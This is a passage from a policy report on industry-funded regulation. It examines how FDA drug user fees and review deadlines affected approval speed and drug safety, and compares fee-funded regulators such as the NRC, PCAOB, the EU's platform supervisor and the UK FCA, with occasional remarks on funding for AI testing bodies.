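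The deadlines also added to FDA staff's workload. The 1997 renewal cut the review target for standard drugs from 12 months to 10 and added deadlines for meeting with companies during drug development. FDA received 1,471 meeting requests in fiscal year 2001. Reviewers estimated that one comprehensive meeting took between 125 and 545 hours of staff time, including preparation. FDA officials told GAO that the workload was causing reviewers to leave and that those who stayed were skipping training. From 1998 to 2000, 10.5% of FDA's medical officers left each year, compared with 4.7% at the National Institutes of Health, although people also left for higher pay in industry. If the deadlines caused experienced reviewers to leave, they reduced the staff FDA needed to meet them.

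### Did FDA save time by lowering its standards?

Review could also have become faster because FDA looked less carefully. A rough test is whether more drugs later left the market for safety reasons. *Industry funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) examined withdrawal rates, as well as approval times both overall and by type of treatment. The breakdown by type helps because overall approval times could fall if more of the drugs were easier to review, even if FDA reviewed each type at the same speed.

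GAO counted safety withdrawals among drugs with new active ingredients. Of the 193 that FDA approved from 1985 to 1992, six (3.1%) left the market. Of the 259 it approved from 1993 to 2000, nine (3.5%) did. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later group would have been withdrawn.

The figures look more alarming over shorter periods. The rate was 1.6% for drugs approved from 1993 to 1996 and 5.3% for those approved from 1997 to 2000, after the renewal shortened the deadlines. But it had been 4.4% for 1985 to 1988, before the fees began. FDA said the numbers were too small to show a real increase, while the auditors stood by their analysis and called for closer monitoring of drugs on the market.

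Withdrawals are also an imperfect measure of careless review. Some drugs had rare side effects that trials missed, and others became dangerous because doctors and patients used them incorrectly. FDA kept the diabetes drug Rezulin on sale despite deaths from liver failure until it had approved safer alternatives. So the withdrawal figures can't establish whether FDA sped up its reviews by making them less careful. The next section covers more direct evidence on decisions made close to a deadline.

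### More staff or a different source of money?

The fees paid for a large expansion of review staff. Full-time-equivalent staff for drug and biologic review rose from 1,277 in fiscal year 1992 to 2,346 in 2000, according to GAO. FDA's white paper *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* gives 2,503 for 2004 and credits the fees with ending slow and unpredictable review. In *How Have User Fees Affected FDA*, Olson credits the program with a 50% increase in review speed and asks how a change in who pays could have such an effect.

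In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Carpenter, Chernew, Smith and other colleagues tested whether approval times depended on who paid for FDA's staff or on how many staff there were. They studied 843 applications that companies submitted between 1977 and 2000. Fees began only in 1992, so for about 15 of those years taxes paid for all of FDA's reviewers. They found that approval times were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff, and concluded that the amount of money for staff mattered much more than where it came from.

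The method estimates the chance that FDA approves a pending application in each month. It also uses data from applications without an approval, since a five-year wait is evidence of review speed even if it has not ended. FDA had approved 523 of the 843 applications. The models also adjusted for lasting differences between companies and between the diseases the drugs were meant to treat, and for a steady trend over time.

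Carpenter's *Commands and Estimates* sets out the statistical runs behind the article. In these runs, 100 additional staff at FDA's drug centre were associated with a median approval time 1.6 to 6.8 months shorter, depending on the choice of model. The association was statistically significant in every run, so its direction is more certain than its size.

One run included a separate variable for the period after the user fee law, which should reflect any effect fees had on review speed other than through added staff, such as by making managers more attentive to the industry. With staff numbers, company, disease, priority rating and the time trend held constant, approval took an estimated 14% or so less time after the law. But the estimate wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.243), and its 95% confidence interval ran from 34% less time to 11% more, so the source of the money could have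 had no effect or a substantial one. The staff effect shrank by about a fifth in this run but remained significant.

The estimate of 3.3 months saved per 100 extra staff can't be applied to the whole expansion. By GAO's count, FDA added 1,069 reviewers between 1992 and 2000, which at that rate would have cut 35 months from a median that was only 27 months in 1993. Part of the problem is that the staff counts differ, since GAO's includes people working on biologics and the study's covers the drug centre. The more basic problem is that the estimate describes small changes around an average of about 1,300 staff, and the gain from each new reviewer must shrink as the queue gets shorter.

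Carpenter acknowledged that the study is observational and cannot fully separate the effect of staffing from that of other changes at the same time. When the model included FDA's priority ratings, approval times fell by about 5% a year with staffing held constant. When it included characteristics of the diseases and political factors instead, they rose by about 7% a year. Staff numbers increased over much of the period, which makes their effect hard to separate from the time trend.

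The source of the money affected where FDA put its staff, even if tax-funded reviewers work as fast as fee-funded ones. FDA's total staff was slightly smaller in 2000 than in 1992, because while drug and biologic review grew, other areas such as food safety and medical devices lost 1,165 full-time equivalents. FDA officials told GAO that this happened because Congress did not fully fund pay rises and because FDA had to keep up its tax-funded spending on drug review to be allowed to use the fees. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that staff growth at the drug centre had served largely to shorten review times and improve related work such as contact with industry, and had not been planned around all of the centre's work.

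FDA also used tax money to meet the deadlines. In fiscal year 1996, it spent $152 million of its appropriation on drug and biologic review, 23% more than the law required. An FDA official told GAO that the agency spent the extra money to be sure of meeting its goals. Taxpayers therefore funded some of the improvement in the years when approval times fell fastest, although the commitments that prompted the spending were part of the fee agreement.

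Staff numbers are the best-supported explanation, because they varied for years before the fees began, and approval times moved with them. The evidence cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the source of the money, because the same 1992 law introduced both. Carpenter's variable for the years after the law would capture the two effects together, even with a much larger sample. Separating them would require a regulator that had deadlines but no fees, or fees but no deadlines.

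## Did drug user fees weaken safety decisions or give industry influence?

Drugs that FDA approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later, according to research led by Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter. FDA economists dispute the result. Industry influence is harder to measure. The fees changed which parts of the agency could grow, but there is little direct evidence that they changed FDA's decisions on particular drugs.

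The effects of review deadlines are easier to study than the effects of fee funding. FDA has relied on fees every year since 1993, so researchers have no recent drugs reviewed by a tax-funded FDA to use as a comparison. But each application has its own deadline, so researchers can compare drugs that FDA approved just before that date with drugs it approved earlier or later.

### Approvals just before the deadline

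If reviewers hurry to meet deadlines, approvals should bunch up just before them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) looked for this pattern in 1,034 drugs with new active ingredients that FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the chance that FDA approves a still-pending drug in each month after submission, adjusting for the year of submission, the size of FDA's drug centre and differences between the largest companies.

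The table gives their hazard ratios, which compare the chance of approval with a baseline in the model.

| Drugs and deadline | Two months before | Deadline month | Two months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, 6 months | 2.1 | 17.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 12 months (1993 to 1997) | 0.4 | 11.7 | 1.5 |
| Standard, 10 months (after 1997) | 0 | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The peak in decisions on standard drugs moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after the 1997 renewal shortened the deadline. Before the fee law, decisions did not bunch around either month. A change in the kinds of drugs companies submitted could hardly have made the peak move with the deadline, so the deadlines almost certainly affected when FDA made its decisions. The pattern is less clear for the 10-month deadline, because the drop in decisions after it was not statistically significant.

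Bunching alone doesn't show that the work was worse, since people often finish work just before it is due. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008, Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether drugs approved near the deadline had more safety problems. Their sample contained 313 drugs that FDA approved between 1993 and 2004, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. FDA had approved 97 of them within two months of the deadline, and about 14% of those later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the other 216. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a new boxed warning, the most serious warning on a US drug label.

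CTV News listed the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the cholesterol drug Baycol and the diabetes drug Rezulin among the drugs approved near the deadline. All four left the market between 2000 and 2005.

### The dispute over the data

FDA checked the sample and found mistakes. In July 2008 Carpenter acknowledged some of them and published corrected figures. He admitted his team had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said FDA's own records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the new figures showed severe problems with 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. Near-deadline drugs were therefore three times as likely to have a severe problem, down from almost five times in the first version.

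These percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the gap would shrink from ten percentage points to about six. Small disagreements over approval dates or warnings can therefore change the result a lot, so the two sides argued over individual drugs.

The 2012 article also examined safety again, using 337 drugs from 1993 onwards. Carpenter and his co-authors compared drugs that FDA approved in the deadline month or the month before with all the others, adjusting for priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's record of approvals, the year of submission and the disease itself. The table shows odds ratios, which for rare events are close to the ratio of the probabilities. The ranges are calculated from the standard errors in the article.

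| Later event | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| Company discontinued a dosage form | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Near-deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The data support a higher risk, but the ranges are too wide to give a precise estimate of how much higher. For withdrawals, the range is 1.5 to 32.

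Carpenter's team also matched near-deadline drugs with similar drugs from the rest of the sample. Results varied with the method, but none of the checks showed a statistically significant advantage for near-deadline drugs.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, a reply to the 2012 article, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reported that the data still contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounders, meaning factors that could affect both when a drug was approved and how safe it later proved. After they corrected the data and added plausible confounders, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, so the agency's side was defending its own record, as Carpenter was defending his own findings.

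The difficulty of a drug's review may be a confounder. A drug that raises hard safety questions may take reviewers all the time they have, so it reaches the deadline because it is risky. This explanation is weakened by the fact that the hardest drugs should overrun the deadline, and those drugs are in the comparison group.

But the comparison group also includes drugs that FDA first sent back with a list of problems and approved in a later round. Those drugs may have been safer because companies had to answer FDA's objections before selling them. In that case, the gap would partly reflect the number of review rounds, even if no one rushed, and the repeat reviews that kept patients waiting would sometimes have protected them.

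### What could go wrong in the last weeks

FDA settles the wording of a drug's label in the final weeks of a review, including the warnings that tell doctors who should not take the drug. In a 2003 survey by the inspector general of FDA's parent department, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried that they had too little time to review and debate applications. Staff and inspectors were also concerned that deadlines made it harder to consult outside advisers and led to rushed labels. The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show that patients were harmed, but it does identify labeling as a step where rushing could affect safety.

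Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs FDA reviewed under deadlines were less likely than earlier drugs to go before an advisory committee. FDA can ask these committees of independent experts to discuss a drug in public before it makes a decision. Near-deadline drugs also seemed less likely than other drugs to go before a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models. In a sample of 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, committee members discussed the label at every one, and the discussion was cursory at only two.

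FDA answered that its deadlines do not require it to approve any drug. Janet Woodcock, then its head of drugs, told CTV News that FDA would not approve a drug before it was ready and could refuse one if there was any question about safety. This is partly convincing, because a refusal also meets the deadline. Carpenter's team concede that a refusal just before the deadline often returns the work to the company and carries much less risk to FDA's reputation than an approval. If so, an overstretched reviewer can refuse a drug instead of rushing to approve it, and many apparently did so around 2000, when repeat rounds of review became more common.

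Carpenter and colleagues' argument depends on missed deadlines being easier to see than careless approvals. A missed deadline is obvious at once and may affect FDA's next fee deal, while a careless approval may come to light years later or never. A reviewer who thinks a drug is probably acceptable but would like another month therefore has an incentive to approve it now. The sample contains only approved drugs, so it can't show how often reviewers in this position refused instead.

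### Faster review and reported reactions

Mary Olson, whose work on review speed appears in the previous section, studied the length of reviews, not how close approvals came to their deadlines. *The risk we bear* (Olson 2008) counted the serious adverse reactions that doctors and patients reported to FDA for drugs it approved between 1990 and 2001. The 310 drugs had 96,751 reported serious reactions in their first two years on sale, including 17,797 deaths, according to AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, paid for part of the work.

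Olson found that a review 10 months shorter was associated with 12% more serious drug reactions and 11% more hospitalizations and deaths from drug reactions. Olson adjusted for how widely doctors prescribed each drug, the patients' age, sex and conditions, the drug's novelty, and whether it was already sold abroad. Earlier sale abroad matters because a side effect may show up in foreign patients before the drug reaches Americans.

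The average review time in her sample fell from 31 months for drugs the FDA approved from 1990 to 1992 to less than 17 months for those approved from 1996 to 2001. If the relationship between review time and serious reactions holds over a fall of 14 months, it implies about 17% more serious reactions per drug. That effect is larger and more general than a few withdrawals, but the estimate relies on voluntary reports. Doctors leave many reactions unreported, and a report shows only that someone suspected the drug.

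Olson also tested whether the fees affected adverse reactions other than by speeding up reviews. After she adjusted for review time, it made little difference whether a company had submitted its drug, or FDA had approved it, after the fee law. AHRQ concludes that the law affected risk mainly by making reviews faster. If so, Congress would have caused much the same increase in reactions by using tax money to shorten reviews by the same amount.

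Comparisons of drugs from before and after the 1992 law give mixed results. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, by Begosh, Goldsmith, Nardinelli and colleagues, found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings. Wolfe (2014), a doctor writing in the *BMJ*, described a newer study that pointed to more boxed warnings and safety withdrawals since the law. Berndt and colleagues found that withdrawals alone did not rise much.

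Boxed warnings are an ambiguous measure of review quality. Begosh and colleagues found that drugs with more early prescriptions were more likely to receive one, presumably because wider use reveals more side effects. FDA also issues more warnings when it monitors drugs more carefully. A rising rate of warnings could therefore reflect worse reviews before approval, better monitoring afterward, or more patients taking the drugs.

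### Weighing earlier access against harm

Delaying a useful drug also harms patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, tried to measure both kinds of harm on a common scale. They used drug sales and FDA review times to estimate how much companies and patients gained from drugs reaching the market sooner. They then estimated how much patients lost from drugs submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrawn for safety reasons.

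The table gives their totals.

| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Gain to drug companies | $7 billion to $11 billion |
| Gain to consumers | $7 billion to $20 billion |
| Combined gain | $14 billion to $31 billion |
| Health equivalent of the gain | 140,000 to 310,000 life years |
| Upper bound on the harm | About 56,000 life years |

The range for consumers depends on how much market power companies have while a patent lasts, since a company that can charge more keeps more of the benefit. The life years are the dollar benefits divided by $100,000, not a count of patients who lived longer. The harm estimate is deliberately extreme because it attributes every withdrawal to the fee laws and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Even so, the gain was 2.5 to 5.5 times as large as that harm.

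The result depends heavily on how many people the withdrawn drugs killed. Vioxx is a test case because it was so widely used. Philipson and colleagues relied on reports to FDA and attributed 1,349 deaths to it. Other researchers used the records of Kaiser Permanente, a large health care provider in California, to compare patients on Vioxx with those on similar painkillers. They estimated that Vioxx caused between 88,000 and 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal.

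The lower figure implies about 38,700 deaths. Philipson and colleagues assumed that a fatal heart attack from Vioxx shortened life by 16.2 years, so the loss would be about 627,000 life years. That is 11 times their upper bound for the loss from all the withdrawn drugs together, and twice their highest estimate of the benefit.

An FDA official dismissed the estimate of Vioxx deaths as the output of a mathematical model, and it does extrapolate from one provider's records to the whole country. It also isn't evidence about whether a slower FDA would have refused the drug. If a tax-funded agency with no deadline would also have approved Vioxx, the fee system did not cause those deaths.

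Estimates of the benefits have the same problem. The fees probably explain only part of the faster approvals, so crediting the fee laws with all the time saved overstates their benefit. Philipson and colleagues' calculation shows that earlier access can be worth a great deal, but it doesn't establish whether the fee laws did more good than harm, because a single widely prescribed drug can change the result from net benefit to net harm, or the reverse.

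### Where companies could gain influence

Deadlines could cause harm even if no company ever asked for a favour. Critics also worry that paying for drug review gives the industry a say in how FDA works. The clearest opportunity for industry influence is the negotiation over the goals letter, which includes companies but not patient groups.

The results of those talks, such as the shorter deadline and the meeting targets of 1997, fit what companies wanted. But the letter does not promise approvals or lower the standard of evidence. Companies kept safety spending out at first, but the 2002 and 2007 renewals let fees pay for monitoring after approval. Companies had some reason to accept this because safety scandals were damaging their sales and reputation.

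FDA publishes minutes of the talks, so outsiders could test the industry's influence by comparing each side's proposals with the final letter. If patient groups' proposals made it into the letter about as often as companies' did, industry's place in the talks would matter less than critics think. The number of meetings is weaker evidence, because finance and administrative detail take up much of the time.

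The rules on what fees can pay for had a more visible effect. Drug review grew while other parts of FDA lost staff, and for ten years no fee money could go to monitoring side effects after approval. According to Carpenter and colleagues, the inspector general also found that FDA had little freedom to move staff to where the work was. These effects could recur each year without any lobbying, because the law already reserved the money for the work companies cared about most.

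It is harder to show that patients suffered as a result. The number of warnings is a poor guide, since better monitoring would produce more of them. A more useful test would be how long after a drug's approval FDA first issued a serious warning about a danger the trials had missed. If that time stayed the same after 2002 and 2007, the earlier restriction probably did less damage than its critics suppose. Some of the programs that lost staff might have shrunk even without drug fees.

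The fees expire every five years unless Congress renews them, which gives FDA a reason to keep its promises to companies. No law requires it to meet the review deadlines, as KFF Health News noted, but Congress has tied renewal to how well it meets them. Managers who expect to lose staff if the fees lapse will take the deadlines seriously, and the bunching of approvals suggests that reviewers did.

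There is also evidence that the threat of expiry is weaker than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues note that FDA began to relax its adherence to the deadlines in the spring of 2008, yet Congress has kept renewing the fees. Companies also lose if the fees lapse, because nobody would be left to review many of their drugs. They therefore can't easily walk away from a renewal, although they can still press for better terms. If expiry affected the substance of decisions, FDA would probably be more lenient in the year or so before each renewal. Carpenter's comparison of drugs by their distance from a review deadline doesn't test for that.

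The broadest worry is that relying on industry money might make FDA staff more sympathetic to drug companies, even without any bargain over a particular drug. Olson's *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* described the 1992 law as making the agency dependent on industry for part of its funding, and fees now cover most of the drug review budget.

There is little statistical evidence that drug user fees weakened safety decisions or gave industry influence. Olson later found no strong link between the fees and adverse reactions once she accounted for review speed. First-round approvals also fell around 2000, the opposite of what one would expect from an agency eager to please its funders.

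These results are not strong evidence that FDA is independent. Companies might submit weaker applications if they expected a lenient agency, which would hold the approval rate down. Serious safety problems are also so rare that a small loosening of standards could go unnoticed. And FDA has relied on fees while reviewing every drug since the early 1990s, so a slow change in attitudes caused by fees would be hard to distinguish from other changes over those years.

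Carpenter, whose findings critics of the fees often cite, rejects the idea that the FDA is passive. When Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, criticised the agency in the *New York Review of Books*, Carpenter replied there that its new leaders had dismissed medical device regulators and reopened old device approvals, and that warning letters about consumer advertising had more than doubled since 2008. This is some evidence that an agency can take money from an industry and still act against it. But drug fees do not pay for device regulation or for reviewing advertising after a drug goes on sale, so these examples come from work where drug fees had the least direct influence.

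### How the design limits pressure

Because a company pays the application fee before the review starts, it can't withhold the money until it sees the result. Resubmissions are free, so FDA can't collect a second fee by refusing a drug.

The annual program fee depends on approval, but it gives FDA little or no financial reason to approve more drugs. The total to be collected is fixed, so an extra product lowers the fee for all the others at the next calculation and adds little or nothing to the agency's income over time.

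The number of payers also matters. Fees on thousands of products go into one pool, so a reviewer's salary doesn't depend on the company whose drug they are reviewing. A company that dislikes a decision can complain to managers or politicians, as it could under tax funding, but it has no payment to withhold.

These protections work against one company that wants one drug approved. They do much less against companies acting together, because the industry can still bargain over total funding, deadlines and the kinds of work that fees support. The evidence fits this fairly well. The changes that researchers can trace are in review speed and the distribution of staff, both of which the industry negotiates over, and there is little evidence of favours to individual companies.

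### Deadlines, earmarks and dependence

Congress can set deadlines without charging fees, as it does for agencies in many fields, from environmental regulation to traffic safety. A tax-funded FDA with a 10-month target would probably also have bunched its approvals in the tenth month. The fees did make the deadlines harder to ignore, because FDA's future income depended partly on meeting them. A government could remove most of that pressure by charging companies without promising them a decision by a certain date. If Carpenter is right about the safety of near-deadline drugs, dropping the deadlines would matter more than changing who pays.

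Tax funding can also restrict how an agency spends its money, since legislators earmark taxes. Congress kept drug user fees but loosened the limits when it allowed the money to be spent on safety monitoring. The remaining problem is that protecting drug review pushes cuts onto other programs, which could happen even if reviewers were completely impartial.

Of these problems, only dependence comes from taking money from the regulated companies. It also has the weakest drug evidence, because researchers have found little sign of it and have no good way to measure it. More safety data from FDA alone would not solve this, since all its recent drug reviews relied on fees. Regulators that get a different share of their income from industry, or set their fees without negotiating with it, offer a better comparison.

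## What happened at other regulators that are funded by the firms they oversee?

The clearest failure among fee-funded regulators came in US banking before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank could switch regulators and pay its fees to the new one. Firms that couldn't switch mostly fought over the total fees and how the regulator divided them. The table compares five systems, which differ in ways that the FDA example alone can't show.

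| Regulator | Who pays | How it divides the cost | Who approves the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Reactor operators, other licence holders and applicants | Hourly bills for specific work, then annual fees for the rest | Congress |
| US audit overseer (PCAOB) | Listed companies and brokers | Mainly by market value | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
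| European Commission, for very large online platforms | The platforms | By number of EU users, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income | The Commission estimates its own costs |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Every firm it authorises | By type and volume of business | Its own board |
| US national bank and thrift regulators before 2008 | The banks they supervised | Mainly by assets | The agencies themselves |

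### Few payers: nuclear power

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI in having few operators, costly projects and a risk of rare disasters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) shows how much the industry must pay. Congress appropriated $971.5 million for the commission, of which $152.6 million was exempt from fee recovery. After small billing adjustments, the commission had to collect $818.8 million. It expected $188.2 million from hourly bills for individual reviews and inspections, which left $630.6 million to collect through annual fees.

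The commission sets its hourly rate by dividing $788.9 million of salaries and overheads by the 2.34 million hours it expects staff to spend directly on regulatory work. The rate rose about 6%, from $318 the year before to $337, even though the spending it covers fell by 3.3%. The main reason was that the commission lost about 121 full-time posts, mostly through voluntary resignations, while its overheads hardly changed.

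Operating reactors account for $527.6 million of the annual fees. The commission divides this equally among 95 reactors, so the fee for each is $5.554 million. If ten closed and costs stayed the same, the fee for each of the other 85 would rise to about $6.2 million. One closure would raise the fee by only about 1%, but if one of five AI developers with equal shares left, the other four would each pay 25% more.

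Fee payers also bear the cost of the regulator's forecasting mistakes. In the late 2000s, the NRC expected a wave of applications for new reactors and hired almost 900 more staff to handle them. According to GAO's *Regulatory Fee-Setting Calculations Need Greater Transparency* (2017), the fees the NRC had to collect rose from about $538 million in fiscal year 2005 to $911 million in 2010. By 2011 it was clear that the wave would not come, but the NRC still had to collect $883 million in 2016. The total has since fallen, which suggests that fee funding delayed the adjustment but did not prevent it.

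Congress has less reason to hold down the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget when the nuclear industry pays for it. *User Fee Programs* (Lietzan 2023), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists this among the concerns about agencies that fund themselves. Legislators may examine a program less closely if it doesn't use taxpayers' money.

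Operators also struggled to check their bills. GAO found that the 2016 fee rule contained errors, left key terms undefined and omitted important calculations. GAO and some of the 13 industry representatives it interviewed could not work out one main component without help from NRC staff. The 2026 rule also took effect late, on 17 August, six weeks before the end of the fiscal year it covered.

Because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills by the hour, companies with new designs can't know the final cost in advance, and they pay more if the regulator is slow. Under NRC guidance, introductory meetings are free but charges start once technical discussions begin, which gives a small company a reason to put off asking for advice. Gilbert, Greenwald and Ibarra (2021), writing for the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, called the fee system a barrier to advanced reactors. Operators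 and analysts made similar complaints in Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*.

Congress responded with the ADVANCE Act of 2024. Since October 2025, companies applying to build advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate that covers the salaries of reactor safety staff but not overheads. The 2026 rate is $154 an hour, so a 10,000-hour review would cost $1.54 million instead of $3.37 million. Taxpayers cover the related overheads, $19.4 million in 2026, because Congress excluded them from the amount the NRC must recover through fees.

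In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set fixed deadlines for its decisions, with caps on fees to enforce them. The commission announced the caps in June 2026 to give companies more certainty about costs, according to NRC (2026), and left the deadlines to a later rule. A cap gives the commission a financial reason to finish on time, because it can't bill the applicant for hours beyond the cap. The caps could create pressure similar to that at the FDA, where reviewers responded to deadlines by approving many drugs just before them. Owners of existing reactors may pay for some of the overruns, since annual fees make up for whatever the hourly bills don't bring in.

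These complaints are about cost, slowness and confusing bills, whereas critics of industry funding usually worry that a regulator will be too lenient. The complaints show that a regulator can depend on a small industry for its budget without keeping that industry happy. They don't prove that the NRC is strict enough, since operators would probably object to the cost of a lenient regulator too.

### Charging the auditor's clients

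Listed companies choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to keep their clients satisfied. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect auditors' work. The auditors' clients provide most of the board's money through an annual fee on listed companies and brokers, so an audit firm can't respond to a harsh inspection report by withholding a large payment. Many companies pay the fee, and their investors benefit from reliable audits.

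Larger companies pay more because the fee is based on market value. For 2026, listed companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB to tighten budget in 2026*. A company with 1% of the combined market value of the listed companies that pay would owe about $2.8 million.

The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, must approve both the budget and the fee of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a process of about ten months. The board outlined its plans in March 2025 and then submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC replied in November, the board adopted a final budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026.

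In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but the provision did not survive the Senate. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB*. The chair's salary fell by 52% and other board members' salaries by 42%. The board's fee fell by 18.4%.

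SEC chair Paul Atkins defended this control as a check on the board's power over audit firms. In a statement that appears in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he said the fee works like a tax on public companies. Board member Stein defended the board's legal power to match private-sector pay as essential to regulating a complex profession, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. A government tester that competes with AI companies for staff would face the same dispute over pay.

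Fee funding did not protect the PCAOB from general budget cuts either. The White House budget office decided that sequestration, automatic federal spending cuts under a 2011 law, applied to the board. The board must hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, although the $22.8 million it held back in 2025 became available again.

Separating the payers from the inspected firms did not prevent KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, from weakening the PCAOB's inspections by other means. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges. The SEC found that KPMG staff had obtained confidential information about which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, and had altered past audit work. Some of the information came from former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues,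 2026) applies the idea of separating payer and evaluator to private AI testing.

### A contested formula: the EU's platform fee

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the European Commission the main supervisor of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year the Commission estimates what this supervision will cost the following year and charges the services in proportion to their average monthly users. It caps each company's total at 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous financial year.

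Counting users was difficult because platforms used different methods and data, and some treated their figures as confidential. For the first fees, in November 2023, the Commission applied one method to every platform, using estimates from the data companies SensorTower and Similarweb. It attached the method to the decision it sent to each company, and Meta and TikTok sued.

TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the user numbers that platforms reported themselves. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (10 September 2025), the General Court of the European Union rejected this argument and held that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. A platform's share of the fee depends on how many users it has relative to the others, so comparable figures mattered more than each platform's own count.

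But the Commission had adopted its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court considered the user count an essential part of the fee, so the method belonged in a delegated act, a general rule that the Commission makes under powers from the legislature. The Commission must consult experts from the member states before adopting a delegated act, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to it. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by attaching the method to individual decisions.

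The court annulled the fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok but kept them in effect temporarily, because it had found no error in the companies' obligation to pay. The Commission had up to 12 months after the judgments became final to adopt the method properly and issue new decisions, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). If nobody appealed, that period ended in November 2026. Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025) reported that the companies would not get refunds in the meantime, and that the Commission defended the fee but conceded that it had to correct the procedure.

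The fees were small for the companies involved. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). This is about 0.05% of the $23.2 billion profit it reported for 2022, which suggests that the cap, rather than its number of users, set its bill. Low fees do not prevent lawsuits, since a company may care more about the precedent or what its competitors pay. An AI fee based on computing power or revenue would need figures that developers also measure differently and often keep secret.

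The fee cap, which is based on net income, created a second dispute. Meta and TikTok complained that a platform with many users but no profit could escape the fee, leaving profitable companies to pay for its supervision. Any amount the cap takes off one company's bill must be paid by the others or go uncollected. A frontier AI developer can also lose money, and under the same cap it would then pay nothing, however much testing its models needed.

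### Firms that pay for their own investigation

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority regulates the conduct of banks, insurers, investment firms and many smaller businesses, and receives no regular tax funding. Each year it works out how much money it needs, sorts firms into groups by type of business and charges each group a share. Within a group, larger firms pay more, with size measured by, for example, income or the insurance premiums they collect. The FCA consults publicly on the rates, but its own board sets the budget. The Treasury appoints most of the board, and parliamentary committees question its leaders.

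Tens of thousands of firms pay fees to the FCA, so few have any financial hold over it. Since 2012 the regulator has also had to pass fines to the Treasury after deducting enforcement costs. Before then, fines reduced other firms' fees, which gave the industry as a whole a financial interest in penalties.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is funded by fees from the many firms it regulates, but this broad funding did not guarantee good supervision. London Capital & Finance, a small firm that sold high-risk bonds to the public, collapsed in 2019 owing more than £230 million to about 11,600 investors. Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge who led the independent investigation, concluded in 2020 that the FCA had not supervised the firm effectively and that its staff had missed or mishandled warnings about the firm's business. Dependence on the firm's money doesn't appear to have caused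 the failure, since a firm of that size contributed very little to the FCA's budget.

The FCA can also charge a single firm for a specific investigation. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can require a report from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The FCA decides what the review covers and either approves the firm's choice of reviewer or, since 2013, appoints one itself. In both cases the report goes to the FCA and the firm pays for it, which keeps the cost of the specialist work out of the FCA's own budget.

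A review of the Royal Bank of Scotland shows that a regulator can obtain damaging findings at a firm's expense and still lack the authority to act on them. In 2014 the FCA commissioned the consulting firm Promontory to examine how the bank had treated struggling business customers. Promontory finished in 2016 and found widespread inappropriate treatment. The FCA published only a summary at first, and a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. The FCA then decided that it could not discipline the bank, largely because most commercial lending was outside its powers.

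Skilled persons can still have conflicts of interest. The large accounting and consulting firms that do much of this work also sell services to banks, and a reviewer may hope for future contracts. The FCA's control over appointments reduces this risk but can't eliminate it where only a few firms have the expertise.

### Banks that could change regulator

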